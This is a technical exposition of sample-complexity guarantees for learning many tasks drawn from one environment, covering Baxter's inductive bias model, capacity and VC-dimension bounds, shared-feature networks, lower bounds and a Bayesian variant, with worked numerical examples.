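# How many tasks a learner must see: sample-complexity guarantees for i.i.d. task environments, from Baxter's model to online learners

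## Tasks drawn from an unknown distribution: the setting

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Ordinary machine learning deals with one problem, or task, at a time. A learner that sees many related tasks can also learn what they have in common, such as a useful set of features, and may then need fewer examples of the next task. Its sample complexity has two parts, the number of tasks, n, and the number of examples per task, m. Researchers call this subject meta-learning, learning to learn, or inductive bias learning.

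Much of the theory starts from a model in Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; published in 2000 but dated 2011 online). Baxter treated tasks as random draws from an unknown probability distribution and worked out how many draws suffice. The model is still in use. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) cites Baxter for the "dual-sampling structure" that any theory of meta-learning has to handle, with a sample of tasks and then a sample of data within each task. Almost every part of the model copies a part of single-task theory, at the level of tasks instead of individual examples.

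### Learning a single task

A task consists of an input space X, an output space Y and a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). In one of Baxter's examples the task is to recognise Mary's face: X is the set of all images, Y is {0, 1}, and P puts its weight on images of faces with their correct labels. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of predicting h(x) when the truth is y. For yes-or-no questions it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions h among which the learner chooses, and the true error of h is its expected loss,

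$$\mathrm{er}_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

The learner does not know P, so it cannot compute this number. It can compute the training error $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_z(h)$, which is the average loss of h on a training set z of m examples drawn independently from P.

The theory makes no assumption about the form of P, so labels need not be a function of the inputs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height: someone 1.80 metres tall could be male or female, so some error remains however many examples the learner has.

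For one hypothesis fixed in advance, the training error is an average of m independent terms and approaches the true error as m grows. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most $2\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2)$. This bound no longer applies when the learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which the two errors stay far apart. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with label −1 below one half and +1 above it. A classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label for any stored input, and answers +1 everywhere else. Its training error is zero for every m, but its true error is one half.

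The remedy is a bound that holds for all hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$ at once, which is called uniform convergence. If every training error in $\mathcal{H}$ is within ε of the corresponding true error, then the hypothesis with the lowest training error has a true error within 2ε of the best in $\mathcal{H}$, no matter how that choice depended on the data. For a finite $\mathcal{H}$ with K members, adding up the K failure probabilities shows that the chance of any training error being off by more than ε is at most $2K\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2)$. The number of examples needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of K. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, a single fixed hypothesis needs 185 examples and a thousand hypotheses need 530.

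### VC dimension and covering numbers

Most hypothesis spaces are infinite, so we need a measure of size other than K. For yes-or-no hypotheses, we can use a measure based on how many ways $\mathcal{H}$ can label a finite set of inputs. $\mathcal{H}$ *shatters* a set of inputs if its hypotheses produce every possible labeling of that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written v here, is the size of the largest set that $\mathcal{H}$ shatters.

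Threshold rules on the number line label points "yes" to the right of some threshold and "no" to the left. They shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives "yes" on the left point and "no" on the right one, so v = 1. Rules that label points "yes" only inside an interval shatter any two points but no three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so v = 2. Straight-line classifiers in the plane have v = 3.

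By a result known as Sauer's lemma, a space of VC dimension v can label m ≥ v points in at most $(em/v)^v$ ways, which for large m is far fewer than the $2^m$ conceivable ones. This count can take over the role of K, after a technical step that compares the training set with a second, imaginary one. The result is the classical bound that Baxter states as Theorem 1. For any P, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every h in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

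$$\mathrm{er}_P(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}_z(h) + \sqrt{\frac{32}{m}\left(v\ln\frac{2em}{v} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Leaving logarithms aside, the gap shrinks like $\sqrt{v/m}$. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview chapter from the 1990s, adds that the rate improves to $v/m$ if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a hypothesis with zero error and the learner always picks a hypothesis that fits the training set perfectly. The constants are very loose. With $v = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.54 at 10,000 examples and 0.19 at 100,000. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing how the required $m$ grows with $v$ than for estimating $m$ in a particular problem. It does correctly separate learnable from unlearnable spaces. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that uniform convergence holds if and only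 if the VC dimension is finite. The space of all functions, which includes the memorising classifier, has infinite VC dimension because it shatters every finite set.

When outputs are real numbers, theorists measure the size of a function class with covering numbers instead. For a given distance between functions and accuracy ε, the covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of at least one of them.

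Suppose the distance between two functions is their average absolute difference. To cover the constant functions h(x) = c, with c between 0 and 1, to within ε = 0.1, five functions are enough, those with c = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but four are not. If the input interval is split into three pieces with a separate constant on each, choosing one of the five values for each piece gives a cover of 5³ = 125 functions, and p pieces give $5^p$. The size of this cover grows exponentially in the number of adjustable parameters, so its logarithm grows in proportion to that number, which is how parameter counts enter sample-complexity bounds.

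The distance depends on the distribution of the inputs, which the learner does not know. Baxter therefore takes the largest covering number over all distributions and calls it the *capacity* of the class. He covers the losses $\ell(h(x),y)$ rather than the hypotheses because the bound has to control the losses.

All these results bound only the gap between training error and true error. The learner cannot find a good hypothesis if $\mathcal{H}$ contains none, however much data it has, and the gap closes slowly or never if $\mathcal{H}$ is too rich. The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ is the learner's *inductive bias*, and a human expert usually makes it, for instance by picking the features. With only one task, having the learner choose $\mathcal{H}$ gains nothing, because the ideal $\mathcal{H}$ would contain only the best hypothesis, and finding that space is the same problem as finding the hypothesis.

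### The environment and the two-stage draw

Baxter addresses this by placing the learner in an *environment* of tasks, which is a probability distribution Q over tasks, each of which is itself a distribution over input-output pairs. His standard illustration is handwritten character recognition. "Distinguish A from all other characters" is one task, "distinguish B from all other characters" is another, and Q determines how likely the learner is to meet each. Removing small rotations, shifts and changes of size from the image helps with all of these tasks, so a good bias for this environment would include that preprocessing step, along with anything else the characters share that nobody has thought of. Baxter also mentions face recognition, spoken word recognition, and medical problems in which doctors predict many diseases from the same pathology tests.

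The learner knows neither Q nor any of the tasks. It receives data in two stages:

1. Nature draws n tasks $P_1,\dots,P_n$ independently from Q.
2. From each task $P_i$ it draws m examples independently, which form the training set $z_i$.

Baxter arranges the result in a table with n rows and m columns and calls it an (n, m)-sample. The rows all have the same length mainly to simplify the analysis.

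Examples in the same row of this table share a task, so the nm examples are not nm independent pieces of evidence about the environment. A million images for the letter A don't show whether the features that identify A would also identify B. The unit of observation for learning about Q is the task. Similarly, one of the bounds in *Learning to Infer* (2026), a paper on statistical inference through meta-learning, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of independent training tasks, up to complexity and confidence factors.

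The learner has a *hypothesis space family* $\mathbb{H}$, a set of candidate hypothesis spaces from which it must select one, instead of a single fixed space. If the family's only member is the space of all functions, the learner has no restriction to learn. If no member contains good solutions to most tasks in the environment, the search fails however many tasks the learner sees. A person still has to choose the family, and Baxter calls this remaining human prior the hyper-bias. He argues that a hyper-bias can be much weaker than a bias, because it is easier to say that some small set of good features exists than to say what the features are.

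Most of the later theory studies this case, shared features. A *representation* f maps each input to k numbers, the features, and serves every task. A *head* g is a simple function from those k numbers to a prediction, and each task has its own. Each candidate f defines one hypothesis space, the set of all g∘f as g varies, and the family consists of these spaces. In Baxter (2019), *Learning Model Bias*, a short paper from the mid-1990s, f and the heads together form a neural network. An example from task i passes through the shared part f and then only through the output network $g_i$. The error signal travels back along the same path, so every task trains f, but only task i trains $g_i$.

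The two parts can differ greatly in size. Suppose the inputs are images of d = 784 pixels, and f has one hidden layer of 100 units and k = 20 outputs. Then f has W = 100 × 785 + 20 × 101 = 80,520 adjustable parameters, and a linear head has 21. A learner that already has a good f needs to fit only those 21 for a new character. Baxter's main theorem bounds how many tasks, and how many examples of each, suffice to find a good f.

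### Two ways to measure success on new tasks

There are two natural ways to score a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, or the representation behind it, on tasks the learner has not seen, and theorems differ in which one they bound. Baxter uses the *best-head error*,

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big(\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big).$$

The error of $\mathcal{H}$ is the lowest true error that any hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves on a new task, averaged over tasks. With shared features, this is the average error when each task gets its best possible head. The definition assumes that this head is chosen with knowledge of P rather than trained.

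The alternative is the *transfer risk*, defined for a learning algorithm A that turns a training set into a hypothesis:

$$R_Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P^m}\,\mathrm{er}_P(A(z)).$$

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, describe transfer risk using a four-step test: draw a task, draw m examples of it, fit a head to those examples on top of the learned representation, and measure the loss on a fresh example of the same task. The transfer risk is the expected value of this loss, which is the average loss a user of the representation will see on new tasks.

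A head trained on m examples cannot have lower average error than the best head, so the best-head error is at most the transfer risk. Maurer (2005) proved this inequality in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning* and noted that a bound on transfer risk therefore also bounds best-head error. A small best-head error does not guarantee good predictions, however, because the learner may fail to find the best hypothesis from a finite sample. For example, if $\mathcal{H}$ contains all functions and the environment has no label noise, the best-head error is zero, but a learner using $\mathcal{H}$ may return a classifier that only memorises its training examples. Maurer also observed that Baxter never stated a bound on transfer risk, although one follows if the capacities of all the spaces in the family have a common upper bound.

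A third number is the only one the learner can actually compute. It is the training estimate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf z}(\mathcal{H}) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_{z_i}(h),$$

the lowest training error available in $\mathcal{H}$ on each task, averaged over the n tasks. Baxter notes that this is a biased estimate of the best-head error (biased now in the statistician's sense), and the direction is easy to work out. On any task, let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest true error. The training error of h* is right on average. The minimum over $\mathcal{H}$ is never higher than the training error of h*, and it is lower whenever some other hypothesis happens to fit the sample better. On average, then, the estimate comes out too low or at best exactly right.

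A toy environment illustrates all three numbers. The input carries no information, so the learner can only answer "always 0" or "always 1". The label is 1 with probability 0.6 in half of the tasks and with probability 0.4 in the other half. The learner predicts the majority label among its m examples. The expected values are as follows.

| Examples per task, m | Training estimate | Best-head error | Transfer risk |
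|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

With one example per task, the learner always fits its data perfectly but predicts barely better than chance. More tasks do not help. With three examples each, even a million tasks would give a very precise average at the wrong value, 0.24. Only a larger m closes the gaps on either side of 0.40, so guarantees for best-head error require a minimum m as well as a minimum n. The gap on the right also persists in more complicated settings. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that choose actions to earn rewards. Its error bound includes a term for adapting to each task, which stays above zero even with infinitely many training tasks.

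Best-head error and transfer risk are both averages over Q, so either can be low even if results are bad on rare tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound how common such tasks are. The probability of drawing a task whose best error in $\mathcal{H}$ is at least γ is at most $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})/\gamma$. For example, if the best-head error is 0.05, at most one task in ten can have a best error of one half or worse, though the inequality does not identify which tasks these are.

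### What the i.i.d. assumption says

The abbreviation i.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed". Applied to tasks, it packs several conditions together.

- The training tasks are independent draws. Knowing the first nine tasks gives no information about the tenth beyond what Q already gives.
- Q is fixed. It does not drift while the learner gathers data, and the order of the tasks carries no information.
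- Future tasks come from the same Q as the training tasks.
- The learner does not influence which tasks come. If it picked its next task in light of what it had found difficult so far, the tasks would no longer be independent draws from Q.

Baxter's guarantee that the training estimate is close to the best-head error holds for any distribution Q over tasks, even if the tasks don't resemble each other. How related the tasks are affects whether that error is small. If they share nothing that the family can express, the learner will correctly find that no space in the family does well.

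Von Luxburg and Schölkopf discuss how plausible these conditions are for the examples within a single task, and their cases carry over to samples of tasks. A large collection of digits written by many different people is reasonably close to an independent sample. In drug discovery, however, the compounds with known labels are the ones that chemists thought worth an expensive test, so they do not represent compounds in general. Tasks are at least as vulnerable to this kind of selection, since somebody usually decides which problems are worth collecting data for. In *Transfer Meta-Learning*, Jose and Simeone (2020) single out the condition on future tasks as one that may fail in practice, and they analyse learners whose new tasks come from a different environment. When the conditions fail, guarantees need other assumptions.

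### Multi-task, meta- and lifelong learning

Three neighbouring problems share this vocabulary, including multi-task learning and meta-learning. In *multi-task learning*, the n tasks are fixed, the goal is to predict well on those same tasks, and the learner keeps both the representation and the n heads. This doesn't require an environment, and Maurer and colleagues prove their multi-task bound without any assumption about where the tasks came from. In *meta-learning*, the learner keeps only the representation and uses it on new tasks from Q, which makes sense only if the same distribution generates the old and new tasks.

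A learner can solve the first problem without solving the second. In *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter trained networks on symmetric Boolean functions, whose value depends only on how many of the ten input bits are 1, using inputs with between one and four 1s. A network trained on 131 examples of a single function predicted that function perfectly, but its representation did not separate inputs with two, three and four 1s, because the function did not distinguish them. The representation would have been useless for learning a later function that did. When Baxter trained a network on 13 functions, with only 31 examples of each, the representation separated all four groups.

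*Lifelong learning* adds the condition that tasks arrive one after another, and the learner has to use what it has so far, often without room to store old data. Baxter speaks of a potentially infinite stream of tasks, but his theorems concern a learner that has all n training sets at once. *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* (2018) keeps the environment and the transfer risk, but its learner updates its representation as each new dataset comes in, without needing to memorise the earlier ones. Tasks that arrive in sequence may or may not be i.i.d. The stream can consist of independent draws from a fixed Q, in which case the learner's difficulty lies in memory and computation, or it can drift, repeat itself or respond to what the learner does.

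## Baxter's theorem and what it gives for shared features

### A finite list of representations

Suppose a learner has a list of K candidate representations and can look up, for every training task, the error that each candidate would have with its best possible head. This removes all uncertainty about the individual tasks and leaves only uncertainty about the environment. For any one candidate, the best-head errors on the n training tasks are independent numbers between 0 and 1, because the tasks are independent draws from Q. Their expected value is the candidate's best-head error on the whole environment. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also lies behind the single-task bound for one fixed hypothesis, this expected value exceeds the average over the n tasks by more than ε with probability at most $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. Adding up the K failure probabilities (a union bound) shows that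 none of the K averages is too low by more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For K = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,980 tasks. For a million candidates, it is about 3,360. The calculation is the same as for a finite hypothesis space, with tasks in place of examples.

In reality the learner has only m examples of each task, and it must choose the heads too. Say there are R possible heads. There are then $K R^n$ ways to pick one representation and n heads. For any one of these combinations, the training error averaged over all tasks is an average of nm independent losses, so it is too low by more than ε with probability at most $\exp(-2nm\varepsilon^2)$. A union bound over the combinations gives

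$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln R + \frac{\ln (K/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The term for the representation is divided by n because all the tasks supply evidence about the same choice, but the term for the heads, ln R, does not shrink as n grows because every task needs its own head. With R = 1,000 and the other numbers as before, a task learned alone needs about 3,360 examples, ten tasks need about 1,580 each, and 1,980 tasks need about 1,380 each. When both conditions hold, the best-head error of every candidate is at most its training estimate plus 2ε, except with probability 2δ.

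### The theorem and its two capacities

The main theorem in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* extends this argument to infinite families. It replaces K and $KR^n$ with covering numbers, and Baxter defines one capacity for each.

The *task-level capacity* replaces K. For each hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ in the family, $\mathcal{H}^*(P) = \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is the lowest error it can reach on task P. Two spaces are close if their lowest errors differ little on average over tasks drawn from Q. The capacity $\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}^*)$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every $\mathcal{H}^*$ to within ε, for the worst possible Q. Two spaces containing quite different hypotheses therefore count as one if they have the same lowest error on each task.

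The *data-level capacity* replaces $KR^n$. Pick n hypotheses $h_1,\dots,h_n$, all from the same space, and consider their average loss on one example from each task,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h_i(x_i),y_i).$$

The set $\mathbb{H}_\ell^n$ contains all such functions, for every space in the family and every choice of n hypotheses from that space. Its capacity $\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}_\ell^n)$ is the number of functions needed to approximate them all to within ε, for the worst possible sequence of n tasks. This definition connects the tasks only by requiring their hypotheses to come from a common space.

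Baxter's Theorem 2 assumes losses between 0 and 1, and a mild technical condition on the family that almost any practical one meets. It holds for every environment Q. If

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon/32,\mathbb{H}^*)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}
\quad\text{and}\quad
m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon/32,\mathbb{H}_\ell^n)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

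then with probability at least 1 − δ every $\mathcal{H}$ in the family satisfies

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf z}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon.$$

The bound holds however the learner picks its space, even if the learner doesn't find the lowest training error on each task. Gradient descent may stop at worse heads, but their training error is still at least as large as the training estimate, so adding ε to it gives an upper bound on the best-head error. The theorem does not cover computing time.

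### Why it holds

The proof places a third quantity between the training estimate and the best-head error. This is the lowest true error that $\mathcal{H}$ can reach on each sampled task, averaged over the n tasks:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{er}_{P_i}(h).$$

The learner cannot compute this average, but if it is close to both the best-head error and the training estimate, those two must be close to each other. Baxter allows half of the permitted error and half of the failure probability for the gap between the average and each of these quantities.

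*From the environment to the tasks.* The numbers $\mathcal{H}^*(P_1),\dots,\mathcal{H}^*(P_n)$ are independent draws with mean $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})$. This is an ordinary single-task learning problem in which each "example" is a whole task and each "hypothesis" is one of the functions $\mathcal{H}^*$. The standard uniform-convergence argument, with n as the sample size, gives the condition on n. This condition doesn't involve m, so extra examples can't make up for missing tasks.

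The step from the tasks to the data treats the n tasks as fixed. If the average lowest training error and the average lowest true error are too far apart for some space, then that space contains n hypotheses, one per task, whose average training and true errors are also too far apart. When the average lowest training error is the smaller of the two, the hypotheses that achieve it have this property, because their true errors cannot be below the lowest true errors. When the average lowest true error is smaller, the same argument works with training and true errors exchanged. It is therefore enough to bound the gap between average training and true error for the combinations in $\mathbb{H}_\ell^n$. Because the tasks are fixed, all nm examples are independent, which gives the factor 1/n in the condition on m.

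Both parts rely on one technical result for infinite classes, which uses an imaginary second sample of the same size as the real one. If some function's training error is far from its true error, then with probability at least one half its errors on the two samples are also far apart, because the second sample is probably accurate for that one function. The floor of $64/\varepsilon^2$ in both conditions ensures this. Each example is then swapped with its counterpart in the second sample with probability one half. Both examples come from the same task, so swapping them leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even though different tasks have different distributions. When the examples are held fixed and only the swaps are random, a finite cover can replace the infinite class. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large gap for each member of the cover, and a union bound extends this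 to the whole cover.

The proof also produces the large constants. The theorem has 256 where the finite calculation for n had 1/2, a factor of 512. Baxter halves the permitted error three times, once for the two gaps, once for the second sample and once for the cover, and each halving multiplies the constant by four. The remaining factor of eight comes from working with differences between two samples and from the way he measures error. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, has 288 instead of 256, and Baxter says there that he had not put much effort into optimising the constants.

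### Badly served tasks and the zero-error case

Combined with the theorem, the earlier Markov bound on rare bad tasks becomes something the learner can check. The probability that a new task has a best error of γ or more is at most

$$\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf z}(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

again with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. With a training estimate of 0.02 and ε = 0.1, up to 24% of new tasks could have a best error of one half or worse. Even a perfect training record only brings this down to 20%, so a useful statement about bad tasks requires a much smaller ε than a useful statement about the average.

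A small ε is expensive when the requirements grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Baxter shows that they grow only like 1/ε if the learner accepts a weaker inequality, for example

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le 3\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf z}(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon.$$

The factor $256/\varepsilon^2$ then becomes $128/\varepsilon$ in both conditions, which makes the required number of tasks 20 times smaller at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. When the learner finds a space with zero training error on every task, the tripled term vanishes and the weaker inequality gives the same bound as the original. Fewer tasks are needed because losses that are nearly always zero vary little, so their average converges quickly. In *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter mentions that the $1/\varepsilon$ rate can also be obtained for squared loss when every space in the family is convex.

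### From capacities to parameter counts

To apply the theorem to shared features, we need the two capacities of the family $\{\mathcal{G}\circ f : f\in\mathcal{F}\}$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possible representations and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of possible heads. Baxter measures the distance between two representations f and f′ by the largest difference in loss that any single head can produce between them, averaged over the inputs. Write $\mathcal{C}_{\mathcal{G}}(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F})$ for the capacity of $\mathcal{F}$ under this distance and $\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathcal{G}_\ell)$ for the capacity of the heads together with the loss. His Theorem 6 then says

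$$\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}^*) \le \mathcal{C}_{\mathcal{G}}(\varepsilon,\mathcal{F}),
\qquad
\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,\mathbb{H}_\ell^n) \le \mathcal{C}(\varepsilon_1,\mathcal{G}_\ell)^n\;\mathcal{C}_{\mathcal{G}}(\varepsilon_2,\mathcal{F}).$$

The inequality for $\mathbb{H}^*$ holds because, if f and f′ differ little under every head, their best-head errors on any task are nearly equal. For $\mathbb{H}_\ell^n$, we choose a nearby representation from a cover of $\mathcal{F}$ and then, for each of the n tasks, a nearby head from a cover of $\mathcal{G}_\ell$. The numbers of choices multiply, as in $KR^n$.

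Baxter's networks have d inputs, one hidden layer and k feature outputs, with W adjustable parameters in all. Each head is a linear function of the k features plus a constant, passed through a squashing function that keeps the output between 0 and 1. He assumes squared loss, bounded parameters and a squashing function of limited steepness. As with the piecewise constant functions of the previous section, the logarithm of the cover grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Theorem 7 gives

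$$\ln\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}^*) \le 2W\ln\frac{\kappa'}{\varepsilon},
\qquad
\ln\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}_\ell^n) \le 2\big((k+1)n+W\big)\ln\frac{\kappa}{\varepsilon},$$

where κ and κ′ are constants that Baxter does not evaluate. Substituting these into Theorem 2 produces Theorem 8, in which the sufficient numbers are of order

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(W\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln\frac1\delta\right),
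\qquad
m \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\Big(k+1+\frac Wn\Big)\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\frac1n\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

For fixed ε and δ, on the order of W tasks, with on the order of k + W/n examples each, are enough. The formula for examples per task goes back to Baxter's *Learning Internal Representations* (COLT 1995), which writes it as a + b/n, where a is for the part that each task needs separately and b is for the shared part.

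Multiplying m by n gives order nk + W examples in total, which is the number of parameters in a network with n heads. Baxter points out that this agrees with older results for ordinary classifiers with many classes. A face recogniser with one output per person is such a network, and its designer could already use the parameter count to work out how many examples to collect for the people in the training set. By Theorem 8, if the training set includes enough people, the same features will also be good for telling apart people outside it.

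### When sharing helps

The condition on m is useful even to a learner that will face no new tasks. Baxter's Theorem 4 covers n fixed tasks and requires order k + W/n examples of each, with smaller constants and no condition on n. The character-recognition network of the previous section had W = 80,520 representation parameters and k = 21 parameters in each head. Up to factors that depend on ε and δ, the number of examples it requires per task is therefore proportional to 21 + 80,520/n, which falls as the number of tasks grows.

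| Tasks learned together, n | Parameters per task, k + 1 + W/n | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,541 | 80,541 |
| 100 | 826 | 82,620 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 101,520 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 290,520 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 2,180,520 |

Up to about a thousand tasks, adding tasks hardly raises the total number of examples. The two parts of the requirement are equal at n = W/(k + 1), here about 3,800 tasks. Beyond that point, learning more tasks together can at best halve the number of examples each task needs. A guarantee for *new* tasks requires n of order W, which is well past this point, and with that many tasks a learner needs only order k examples per task. Most of the reduction in examples per task described by k + W/n therefore occurs at task counts where the theorem gives no guarantee for new tasks.

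In *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter calls the ratio between the requirement for one task and the requirement for n tasks the *n-task gain*. For shared features it is roughly

$$\frac{k+W}{k+W/n}.$$

The gain is close to n if the representation is much larger than the heads, because almost all the examples from every task go towards fitting the shared part, and close to 1 if the heads are much larger, because the tasks are then essentially learned separately. The gain in the bounds also ranges from 1 to n for any hypothesis space family, since $\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}_\ell^n)$ lies between $\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}_\ell^1)$ and $\mathcal{C}(\varepsilon,\mathbb{H}_\ell^1)^n$. *Learning Internal Representations (PhD Thesis)* (2019), Baxter's thesis from 1995, concludes that a learner with one task to solve should collect as many related tasks as it can.

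Relatedness matters because adding tasks can raise the training error, even though it never loosens the bounds. If new tasks depend on features that the old tasks do not use, k features may be too few for all of them, and the fit may worsen on every task. Baxter cites experiments by Rich Caruana, an early researcher on multi-task learning, as evidence that grouping too many tasks together can hurt. Within the theory, the remedy is to increase k, but each task then needs more examples.

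### Lower bounds for threshold networks

All of these results are upper bounds. They show that a certain amount of data is enough, but comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that learning tasks together takes fewer examples than learning them apart. For that we need a lower bound, a number of examples below which every algorithm fails on some tasks. Lower bounds are hard to prove for real-valued outputs because a single real number can carry unlimited information. Baxter therefore proves his for networks whose units all output +1 or −1, depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold.

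The VC dimension has a natural extension to n tasks. Arrange inputs in a table with n rows and m columns, and label each row with its own hypothesis, all n hypotheses coming from the same space. The family shatters the table if it can produce all $2^{nm}$ labelings. Let $d_{\mathbb{H}}(n)$ be the largest m for which it shatters some table. Baxter proves that

$$m \ge \frac{88}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\,d_{\mathbb{H}}(n)\ln\frac{22}{\varepsilon}+\frac1n\ln\frac4\delta\right)$$

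examples per task are enough to bring average training error and average true error within ε of each other on n fixed tasks. He also proves that, for ε and δ below 1/64, no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $d_{\mathbb{H}}(n)/(616\,\varepsilon^2)$. Below that number, there are always n tasks on which the algorithm's average error exceeds the best achievable by more than ε, with probability at least δ.

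We can construct such tasks from a table of inputs that the family shatters. Each input gets a random label, and one of the two labels is slightly more likely, with probability $(1+\beta)/2$. The learner has to find out which label is more likely for each input. Since the family can produce every labeling of the table, the more likely label of one input gives no information about that of any other. Detecting a bias of size β takes roughly $1/\beta^2$ observations of an input's label, but the m examples of a task provide only $m/d_{\mathbb{H}}(n)$ observations per input on average.

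It remains to find $d_{\mathbb{H}}(n)$. For a threshold network with l hidden units, Baxter shows that

$$\frac12\left(\left\lfloor\frac{W}{2n}\right\rfloor+k+1\right) \le d_{\mathbb{H}}(n) \le 2\left(\frac Wn+k+1\right)\log_2\big(2e(k+l+1)\big),$$

where the lower limit requires at least three inputs, at least as many hidden units as features, and no more features than inputs. There are two ways to build a table that the family shatters, and they account for the two terms of the lower limit. With the representation fixed, the heads alone can shatter k + 1 inputs in every row. Alternatively, the whole network can shatter more than W/2 inputs, and dividing these among the rows gives each row about W/(2n). A threshold network with the dimensions of the character recogniser has a $d_{\mathbb{H}}(1000)$ somewhere between 31 and 1,900.

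So k + W/n is the right form for these networks, up to logarithmic factors, but the constants differ widely. At ε = 0.01, the multiplier of $d_{\mathbb{H}}(n)$ is about 800,000 times larger in the sufficient number than in the necessary one.

The lower bound gives the number of examples needed for each of n fixed tasks. Baxter also wanted to prove that learning features that work on new tasks requires on the order of W *tasks*, but reported that he could not. Later authors did find limits on the rate. According to *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025), the $1/\sqrt n$ dependence on the number of tasks in the best current bounds cannot be improved.

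### The Bayesian version

The difficulty with real-valued outputs led to a second model, which measures information instead of counting examples. In Baxter (1997), *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling*, the environment is an objective prior, meaning that tasks are actually drawn from it. The learner does not know this prior but has a set of candidates that includes it. It starts with a distribution over the candidates, called a hyper-prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule as task data come in. Its loss is the extra information it needs to encode a task's next observation, compared with someone who knows that task's distribution. Baxter (2019), *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, the conference paper that preceded the journal article, calculated this loss for smooth models with a parameters specific to each task and b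 shared ones. After m observations of each of n tasks, the loss per task is close to $\frac{1}{2m}(a+\frac bn)$ when the learner treats the tasks as related, $\frac{1}{2m}(a+b)$ when it learns them separately, and $\frac{a}{2m}$ when it knows the true prior from the start. For neural-network features, a is the number of weights in a head and b the number in the representation, so a + b/n has the same form as the earlier k + W/n. Because these expressions are asymptotic equalities, they prove the advantage of learning tasks together, which upper bounds alone only suggest. However, the model assumes that the true prior is among the candidates, and the formulas hold only in the limit of many observations per task.

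### The bound in numbers

Take a small network with W = 1,000 representation parameters and k = 20 features, and set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Baxter leaves κ and κ′ open, so set both to 1, which is optimistic. The condition on the number of tasks becomes

$$n \ge \frac{256}{0.01}\big(\ln 160 + 2{,}000\,\ln 320\big) \approx 295 \text{ million}.$$

With that many tasks, the condition on m requires about 6.2 million examples per task. The heads account for all but one of those examples, because the representation's term is divided by the number of tasks, 295 million. The full training set would hold about $1.8\times10^{15}$ labelled examples. If κ′ were 1,000, the number of tasks would rise to about 650 million. If the learner reached zero training error on every task, the 1/ε version would reduce the original 295 million tasks to about 15 million.

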